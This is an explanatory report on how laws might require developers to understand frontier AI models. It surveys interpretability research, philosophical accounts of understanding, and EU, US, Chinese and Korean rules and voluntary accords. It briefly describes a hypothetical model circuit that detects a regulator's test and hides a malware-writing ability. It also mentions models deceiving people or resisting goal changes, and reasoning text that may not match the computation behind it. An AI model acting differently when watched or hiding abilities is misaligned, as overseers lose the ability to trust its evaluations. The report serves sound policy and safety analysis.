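# Writing rules that require understanding an AI model when there is no settled theory of understanding

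## What does it mean to understand an AI model, and why does a law need a test for it?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers cannot fully explain why they act as they do. Some lawmakers, researchers and AI companies therefore want developers to have a legal duty to explain their models or open them to inspection. The strictest form of this duty, an understanding standard, would require a developer to show that it understands its model well enough to rule out dangerous behaviour. But there is no agreed test for whether a person or company understands a model. Even Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and has pressed for faster research into how models work internally, has said it is unclear what a law should require.

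### How developers make a model they cannot read

A frontier model is a very long calculation. Software cuts a text into short pieces, called tokens, and turns each into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. The simplest kind of layer computes $a = f(Wx)$, where $x$ is the list coming in, $W$ is a table of numbers that multiplies it, $f$ is a simple function (such as one that replaces every negative number with zero), and $a$ is the list that goes on to the next layer. The entries of $W$ are the model's weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. The numbers in $a$ are its activations, which the model computes as it runs and which change with every token. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

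A model's weights start out random and are then set by training software, not chosen by engineers. The software feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and expresses the error as a number $L$. It then shifts every weight $w$ slightly in the direction that lowers the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\partial L/\partial w$ is the rate at which the error grows as $w$ grows and $\eta$ is a small step size. The software repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then adjust the same weights further, using example conversations, ratings of answers, and tasks whose results a computer can check. Improvements come increasingly from this second stage, called post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific review. A model's tendency to refuse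 certain requests also comes largely from post-training, which rewards refusals in some conversations and penalises them in others, without any programmer writing a rule for when to refuse.

So a developer can hold every weight and record every activation, and still have no document that gives the purpose of any of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out these purposes and explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. They look for features, which are patterns of activation that they take to stand for a concept, and for circuits, which are parts of a model that they say carry out a particular behaviour. Single neurons (the individual numbers in a layer's output) are a poor place to look for features. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many researchers suspect a model spreads each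 feature across many neurons, as one of a great number of nearly perpendicular directions.

This work needs white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals (its weights and activations) as well as its inputs and outputs. Outsiders usually have only black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that worries about powerful frontier models motivate much of the research, yet those models are often proprietary and closed to it.

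### Four things that "understanding" can mean

Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell a nurse what dose of a common painkiller is fatal. Understanding that refusal could mean being able to predict it, identify the mechanism that produced it, change it as intended, or give the nurse reasons she can use.

A tester with only black-box access might ask the model ten thousand medical questions and record which ones it refuses. She could then predict its refusals very well without knowing why it refuses, but her predictions may fail the first time a question comes in a form she never tried.

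A researcher with white-box access might trace the refusal to a feature that activates on text about overdoses, and to a circuit that leads from that feature to the words of the refusal. Even if this explanation is correct, the researcher could still be unable to predict, without running the model, which phrasings of the question will activate the feature. Changing the feature could also remove refusals the developer wants to keep, because the same feature may contribute to the refusal when a suicidal teenager asks the same question.

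An engineer can stop the refusals without looking at any feature or circuit, by training the model further on a few hundred conversations in which nurses get direct answers. This situation is common. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark, AxBench, in which written instructions and further training often steered language models better than methods from interpretability research did.

The nurse doesn't need a circuit diagram. If the company tells her that the service withholds information about lethal doses from users whose profession it cannot confirm, and that she can sign in through her hospital, she can act on that or complain about it. That statement may describe company policy accurately without describing the model's computation. Models also produce reasons for their answers. Many write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer, but this text may not describe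 the mechanism behind the answer. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives an early warning about such text. It describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game while a second learned to explain the strategy by imitating human players' explanations. Lipton notes that such explanations can sound plausible without describing how the first model decides.

### What philosophers mean by the word

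The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) distinguishes understanding from knowledge by what each is about. I can know that it is raining by opening my eyes, but to understand something I have to see how it connects with other things. On one family of accounts, these connections are causes. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, starts from the formula that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it, and then shows that grasping an explanation takes more than possessing it. His example is a physics student who has learned by rote which forces to draw on a block sliding down a ramp. The student answers every such exam question correctly and believes the explanation with good reason, yet does not see why the ramp should push on the block at all. In Strevens's view, people grasp a property to the extent that they can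 recognise instances of it, and the student lacks this ability.

A developer's staff could be in that student's position. They might file a correct account of the refusal circuit that they got from a research team, yet be unable to recognize the same circuit in the next version of the model, and an inspector who read only the paperwork would not find out.

Other philosophers base their accounts of understanding on ability. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a car mechanic who can make sense of an engine she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others. De Regt argues in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values* that a theory is intelligible if scientists have the skills to use it fruitfully. A review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives his more exact criterion, that scientists find a theory intelligible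 if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. They understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent.

This looks promising for drafting a rule, since examiners know how to test skills. But the reviewer objects that a just-so story, made up after the fact, could meet all of those conditions. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, also hold that which theories count as intelligible depends on context and can change over time. That makes sense for the history of physics, but in a statute it would mean that the same file could pass one year and fail the next.

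An explanation may leave out or get wrong a good deal, according to Elgin (2022) in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*. To explain how water drips from a tap, physicists treat the stream as a line without width and ignore gravity. Both assumptions are false, but they reveal why different liquids take the same shape as a drop breaks off. A complete and exact account would obscure that pattern. Strevens also allows idealisation, but on the ground that what scientists falsify makes no difference to what they want to explain. *True Enough, by Catherine Z. Elgin* (2020), a review of her book in the journal *Mind*, argues that her main case for separating understanding from truth fails.

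The dispute matters in practice for frontier models, because a simplified account that holds for 999 refusals in a thousand may be excellent science and still miss the case the law was written for. Strevens's condition seems safer to follow, but it is hard to apply. A developer can't know that an omitted detail makes no difference to dangerous behaviour without already knowing a great deal about what causes that behaviour.

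Most of these writers accept that understanding comes in degrees. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, note that there can still be a minimum below which a person does not understand at all. A rule would need such a minimum, and philosophers have not established one. A developer's own confidence cannot take its place. The Encyclopedia reports work by the psychologist Frank Keil on people who feel sure they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken.

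### Understanding a machine

Lipton surveyed what machine-learning researchers meant when they called a model interpretable and found several meanings. Some meant that the model was transparent, which could mean that a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that mathematicians can prove the training procedure will succeed. A frontier model meets none of these conditions, and Lipton notes that a human being doesn't either. Other researchers meant that someone could offer an explanation after the fact, whether or not it matched how the model worked. Lipton advises anyone who claims a model is interpretable to say in which sense, and then show that it is.

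He also explains why people want more from a model than a good test score. Researchers had trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care first would have taken that treatment away.

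*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested how far full access can take an investigator, using a machine whose workings were already known. The study applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip of early Apple and Atari computers, in a simulation accurate down to each of its 3,510 transistors. The researchers had the complete wiring diagram and about 1.5 gigabytes of data for every simulated second as the chip started up three video games. In one experiment they disabled the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 had no effect, removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing some of the others stopped only one game. The transistors in this last group perform small general operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needs at start-up and another does not, but a careless analyst might have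 called one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". The study also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen but which had no direct part in setting it.

Jonas and Kording could see that these results fell short because they knew what a successful explanation would describe: how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, operates on its registers and stores the result, with each module's output explained by its input. Their methods did not recover that explanation. They acknowledge that they used classic techniques naively, on three games, and that a chip is not a brain. A chip also differs from a neural network, and interpretability researchers can choose their inputs far more freely than Jonas and Kording did. Still, the study shows that someone can see everything in a system without understanding it. A rule that gave inspectors every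 weight of a frontier model would give them something they need, just as the simulation needed the wiring diagram, but they would still lack an explanation of how the model works.

Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one correct explanation, although interpretability researchers often write as if it had true parts to discover. When a common tool sorts a network's activations into features, the number of features and how fine they are depend on the experimenter's settings, and nobody has a principled way to choose between the results. Williams and colleagues think this may not be a defect. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and the paper argues that researchers should likewise judge a breakdown of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. It also rejects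 the sharp contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour, because researchers must observe behaviour carefully to know what to explain and to test their hypotheses.

Even when researchers correctly identify a mechanism in a model, someone still has to judge whether it is a fault. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. The first detects a regulator's test and conceals an ability to write malware. The second withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third avoids diagnosing a user with chest pain and directs them to emergency care. A search for concealment might flag all three, but only the first is a fault.

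These papers leave open what an explanation should be checked against. Jonas and Kording could use the engineers' design, but no engineer designed the inside of a trained network. If Williams and colleagues are right, two competent teams could describe the same model differently and both deserve a pass. Lipton's advice still holds, but somebody has to choose the definition and the purpose. Researchers have names for qualities they want in an explanation, such as faithfulness (how closely it matches what the model really computes) and completeness (how fully it covers what matters to the behaviour). But according to Orgad and colleagues, they lack agreed standards and the clear signals of success that other branches of machine learning get from benchmark scores. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) favours building inspection of internals into AI governance,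 because training a model to behave well can leave its internal logic untouched. Yet it also warns auditors of "explanation theater", compelling stories about a model that collapse under scrutiny.

### What a legal duty needs

A legal duty needs a test that an inspector can apply and a developer can foresee. Boiler safety rules are a typical example. An inspector raises the pressure to a specified level and checks whether the boiler holds, without judging whether the owner understands steam. The manufacturer knows that level before building the boiler.

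A rule that says "the developer shall understand its model" gives inspectors no figure to check. Suppose a company submits an account of how its model refuses dangerous requests. One inspector takes understanding to mean prediction, checks the account's predictions against a thousand new requests, and is satisfied. Another takes it to mean knowledge of the mechanism, asks how much of the computation the account covers, and rejects it. The company could not have known which inspector it would get. The vagueness can just as easily help the company, because any developer can produce some explanation, and an official without a standard has no grounds to reject it.

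Lawmakers can partly avoid the problem by testing something other than understanding. A behavioural proxy is a test of what a model does that a rule accepts in place of proof that anyone understands the model. A process obligation is a duty to document a model, assess its risks, admit auditors or follow some other procedure, whatever the result. A capability trigger is a measured level of ability, or a stand-in such as the amount of computing used in training, at which further duties begin. Any of these can contribute to a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

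The phrase "internal audit" has two meanings. In corporate governance, it means an audit by a company's own staff, for which "in-house audit" is the clearer name. AI researchers may mean an audit of internals, which is an examination of a model's weights and activations by anyone inside or outside the company. The difference matters in a statute because a company's staff can complete an in-house audit by reviewing procedures, without examining the model, while an audit of internals need not cover those procedures.

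## What do current rules and proposals demand to know about frontier models?

The main rules for frontier models in the European Union and the United States require developers to publish plans, report on their models, answer officials' questions and, in some cases, let outsiders run tests. None requires a developer to explain how a model's internals produce its behaviour. A few provisions come close to requiring this, mostly in phrases whose meaning is still unsettled.

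### Published plans

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, protects model weights from theft, manages risks from models it uses internally, and uses third parties to assess risks.

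SB 53 therefore requires a company to describe its approach and then follow it. The law sets no minimum quality for the approach, so a company that follows a modest plan is safer from prosecution than one that breaks an ambitious plan. The law also doesn't require an audit. An earlier version of the bill would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

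SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This applies to claims of understanding, such as a company's announcement that it understands its model well enough to rule out a disaster. California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a violation, but would first have to show that the claim was false. That would be hard without a test for understanding, unless the company's internal emails contradicted the claim.

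New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Officials can check most of these requirements from documents, whereas enforcing the ban would have required someone to judge the model itself.

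### Reports on each model

California also requires a report with each new model. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which may be zero. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The EU asks for far more detail. Its AI Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced ones. A provider can meet those duties by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance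 in other ways. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the part on safety, and Meta is not on the list of signatories.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to write a Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report describes the model's architecture and training at a high level. It specifies how the company intends the model to behave, including the topics it should refuse and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message). It also contains all the evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A company must usually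 send an update on its most capable models at least every six months.

The central item is "a detailed justification" of why the model's risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This comes close to a safety case, but a company could write all of it from test results, without mentioning a feature or a circuit. For the chatbot that refuses to tell a nurse a lethal dose, the company might report that it intends such refusals, how often the model refused in tests, and what the model wrote in five of those tests.

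An appendix to the chapter lets signatories do less work on a new model that is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model", provided they have "sufficient visibility" into the earlier model's architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The appendix assumes this visibility "for all models developed by the Signatory itself." That is reasonable for architecture, but propensities include tendencies such as deceiving people or resisting changes to the model's goals. The drafters therefore assumed part of what an understanding standard would make a company prove.

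Annex XI of the AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep for regulators, including "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". A neural network's parameters are chiefly its weights, so this item, read literally, would require providers to understand their models in great detail, and it would apply well beyond frontier models. The drafters may have been thinking of older statistical models, in which a parameter often belongs to a named quantity such as age or income. Under either reading, "as applicable" lets companies argue that the item does not apply to their models.

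### Answers to a regulator

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Since then the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

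The AI Office used the power within weeks, sending providers its first formal requests on 24 August. The requests were headed "Simple request for information", but the lawyer Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the regulator, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were not so simple. He had found the office very cooperative until then. The office now expected companies to have worked out whether their models fell under the rules, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or complied in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk got further questions about Article 55, which requires them to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed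 a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

An official could use Article 91 to ask why a model behaves as it does, and the company might truthfully answer that nobody there knows. That answer would probably not be incorrect or misleading. An official might call it incomplete, but the company would have nothing to add. The office would also need staff who can tell a good explanation from a bad one. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that under ordinary EU hiring rules much of the best talent would go elsewhere.

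China's wording goes further than Europe's. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, providers must explain their training data and the mechanisms of their algorithms when regulators ask, and must give technical help. The measures do not define how detailed the explanation of mechanisms must be. Describing the network's layers and how it was trained might be enough, or a company might have to trace particular behaviours to particular circuits, which it could not do for most behaviours. A separate Chinese framework on AI safety, published as guidance by a national standards committee in 2024, lists poor explainability as a risk and advises developers to reduce it.

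Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, the duty to explain depends on how an AI system is used. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as medicine, hiring and lending, must plan how to explain a result, the main criteria behind it and the data used in training, as far as this is technically possible. Developers of models trained with the most computing must instead identify, assess and reduce risks and report to the government. A Korean bank may therefore have to explain a result when the developer of the underlying model does not. Articles 13 and 86 of the EU's AI Act likewise concern high-risk systems and decisions about individuals. The Korean act also excuses operators from explanations that are not technically possible, and science can so far explain little about how a system built on a frontier model reaches its results.

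### Tests by outsiders

The EU's safety chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model before release, so that outsiders can check the company's claims about what it does. Signatories may skip this if the model is no riskier than an earlier safe one, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. A public call open for 20 business days counts as such a search. The chapter also treats 20 business days as enough time to design and run most evaluations.

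After release, a further group of evaluators gets free access to the most capable version of the model, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This last version matters because testing a model trained to refuse shows little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusals. The company cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. The evaluators see more than an ordinary customer does, but still only text that the model produces.

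In the United States, federal arrangements for outside testing are voluntary. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 under which companies may share models with the government before release. PPC Land reported that the order gives officials 30 days with each model, down from 90 in a draft. Fortune (2026) noted that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome for a fast-moving industry, and that Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

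The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI of every kind.) The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed it with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
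- a team inside the company that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The second layer is an in-house audit. Neither the in-house team nor the outside auditor has to examine a model's weights or activations, because they assess the controls. The first layer, however, assumes that someone can measure alignment, meaning how closely a model's aims and conduct match what people intend. The companies agreed to work out standards at regular meetings among themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves.

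In December the White House added deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, so a company can meet the auditing part of its December commitment just by signing a contract with an auditor.

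Some in the industry now want compulsory testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for a law requiring government testing of the most advanced models before release, and describes reliable testing as "the foundation for understanding AI". That is true if understanding a model means predicting what it will do, but not if it means knowing the mechanism that produces its behavior.

### Access to internals

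Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission the strongest legal right of access in any of these rules. If a provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

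An API lets software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs, so it normally gives only black-box access. Source code sets out the model's layers but does not include the weights. Article 92 does not mention weights or activations, but its phrase "further appropriate technical means" looks broad enough to include them. A provider could object that putting a copy of its weights on a government computer risks theft and is therefore not appropriate.

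Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a provider comply, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article does not list a provider's inability to explain its model as a ground for any of these requests.

The European Commission's safety chapter is more explicit about model internals than the act. Teams that evaluate a model, inside or outside the company, must have "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", to its activations, its gradients (the rates of change that training software uses to adjust weights) and its logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities for the next token). Signatories must weigh this access against the security risks, so the company initially decides what is appropriate.

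Although the chapter provides a right to see activations, it requires no interpretability research. Its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, but no analysis of internals. It does list "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among possible sources of systemic risk. It also mentions "transparency-increasing techniques" as one way to make an evaluation sound, and its example is legible reasoning text that represents the model's inner workings. After a serious incident, a company must give the AI Office a root cause analysis, which an engineer could complete without examining the model's internals. The analysis covers the outputs that led to the harm and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed.

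The drafters had some reason for restraint. They wrote in the preamble that finding the best methods for understanding these models and making them safe "remains an evolving challenge". Requiring particular methods for studying the models' internals might have locked in techniques that researchers still dispute.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He cited as a precedent bank supervisors, who sometimes work on the premises of the banks they supervise. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this at once, without waiting for its competitors.

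Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying for them.

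A month later, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, moved into Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company could not veto their conclusions. But it could require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, is cited as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

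Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the purpose as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and "what the company itself understands". Closing that gap is a sensible aim and would stop a developer from hiding what it knows. But it would only bring evaluators up to the developer's level of understanding, and the case for an understanding standard starts from the belief that this level is too low.

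METR published its first results from this kind of access on 5 November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it publicly differed from Anthropic in finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Readers cannot easily judge who was right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could share its broadest conclusions and list what it could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible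 interpretations, even for the people who had seen it.

Before the arrangement began, the blogger Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the company. He supports the last point with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He writes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. The November disagreement is slight evidence against the charge of closeness, but it does not answer the point about authority, because Anthropic can dismiss METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Public officials would be in a stronger position, and Hungary has proposed placing EU teams inside the laboratories, but those teams would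 also need to know what to look for.

### Amodei's five principles and the charge of regulatory capture

Two months after his first proposal, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would bind every frontier company. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the contents:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
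2. Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public".
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would restrain AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement. It might take the form of a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build the next one.
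5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the fifth principle, Amodei would rather have an agency that holds back models whose safeguards are too weak for their capabilities than a cap on computing, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. OpenAI's leaders published a related proposal on the same day for shared limits on capability that would rise only as companies prove their safeguards. They named no government role or means of enforcement.

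Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". The five principles, as Stanton reports them, consist of process obligations, tests of behaviour and limits tied to capability, but none requires a developer to look inside a model or explain what it finds. The principles are an outline, not a bill. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation the new Democratic Congress enacts.

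The plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026, meaning rules that come to serve the companies they should restrain. Risk assessments, licensed testers and resident evaluators would cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, and Anthropic already has resident evaluators. Anthropic also already waits 14 days before using each new model for research on better models, so competitors would have to adopt practices that Anthropic designed for itself.

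However, the plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, a strange thing to seek if the company only wants protection from rivals. It would also leave companies open to lawsuits and let states pass stricter laws. Amodei argues that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can endanger everyone.

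The charge is stronger where a rule lacks a standard. If nobody has decided what embedded evaluators should see, the first company to host them will largely decide it by example. Similarly, if Congress required companies to understand their models but left the definition of understanding for later, officials would probably ask the companies with the largest interpretability teams to define it.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Who must act | What they must know or show | Who judges it |
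|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models | Documents and answers; access to the model on request | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to comply with the act | Signatories with the most advanced models | Why the risks are acceptable, with test results; no work on internals | The company first, then the AI Office, with reports from external evaluators |
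| California, SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | A published framework that they follow; summaries of risk assessments | The state's attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law, takes effect January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A published framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | The state, with a new office in its financial regulator |
| China, Interim Measures | In force since August 2023 | Providers of generative AI services | Training data and the mechanisms of algorithms, on request | Government regulators |
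| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Law, in force since January 2026 | Operators of high-impact AI; developers of the largest models | Operators: results and main criteria, as far as technically possible. Developers: how they manage risks | The government |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary | Companies that take part | The model itself, before release | The federal government |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines in December 2026 | Six signatory companies | That their controls on models work | An in-house team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
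| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Voluntary, since autumn 2026 | Anthropic | Its safety practices, models and training process | METR, Accenture and other evaluators |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposal, November 2026 | All frontier companies | Risk assessments, test results and serious incidents | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators |

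## What happened when laws demanded explanations of automated decisions?

Laws required explanations of computer-assisted decisions long before frontier models existed. American lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, and since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a broader right to learn how a computer reached a decision about them. Courts and regulators could enforce these duties without a theory of explanation because the laws specify who receives the explanation and, in Europe, what that person should be able to do with it.

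### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The GDPR gives people the strongest rights over decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Articles 13 to 15 entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 22 usually lets them contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to step in. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in the preamble, which is not binding by itself, so lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

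In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, settled that argument in favour of the right. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. But the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the decision thought the agency had done enough, so CK went to court again.

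The second court had to decide what the agency should disclose. It appointed an expert, who said the agency should disclose the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted it to disclose the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's account. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether "meaningful information" covered all of this, and whether trade secrets could limit it.

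The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Some translations of the GDPR call for useful information and others for relevant or significant information, and the court decided that these meanings complement one another. It gave more weight to the purpose of the right, which is to help people contest decisions effectively. To do that, they need to understand the reasons for a decision, so the explanation must be concise and intelligible enough for them to use.

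Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets that test. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. If it claims trade secrecy, it must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally let companies refuse requests for explanations by citing trade secrets.

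The words "actually applied" also mean that an explanation must describe the real assessment. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it described to CK, it had to explain the difference. She had reason to doubt the agency's account because it pointed towards approval, but the operator had refused her. A false explanation that fitted the refusal would have been much harder to detect, and the CJEU did not require companies to give customers a way to verify what they are told.

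### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The American duty asks for less, and an inspector can check it more easily. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refused applicant must receive the principal reasons or be told of the right to request them. A lender cannot simply cite its "internal standards" or a failing score, according to the passage of the regulation quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

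The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, explains the requirements in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to name it in the letter, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. When a lender uses both a scoring system and human judgement, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed.

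An inspector can check such a letter against the lender's scoring records without anyone having to decide whether the applicant or the lender understands why old cars predict missed payments.

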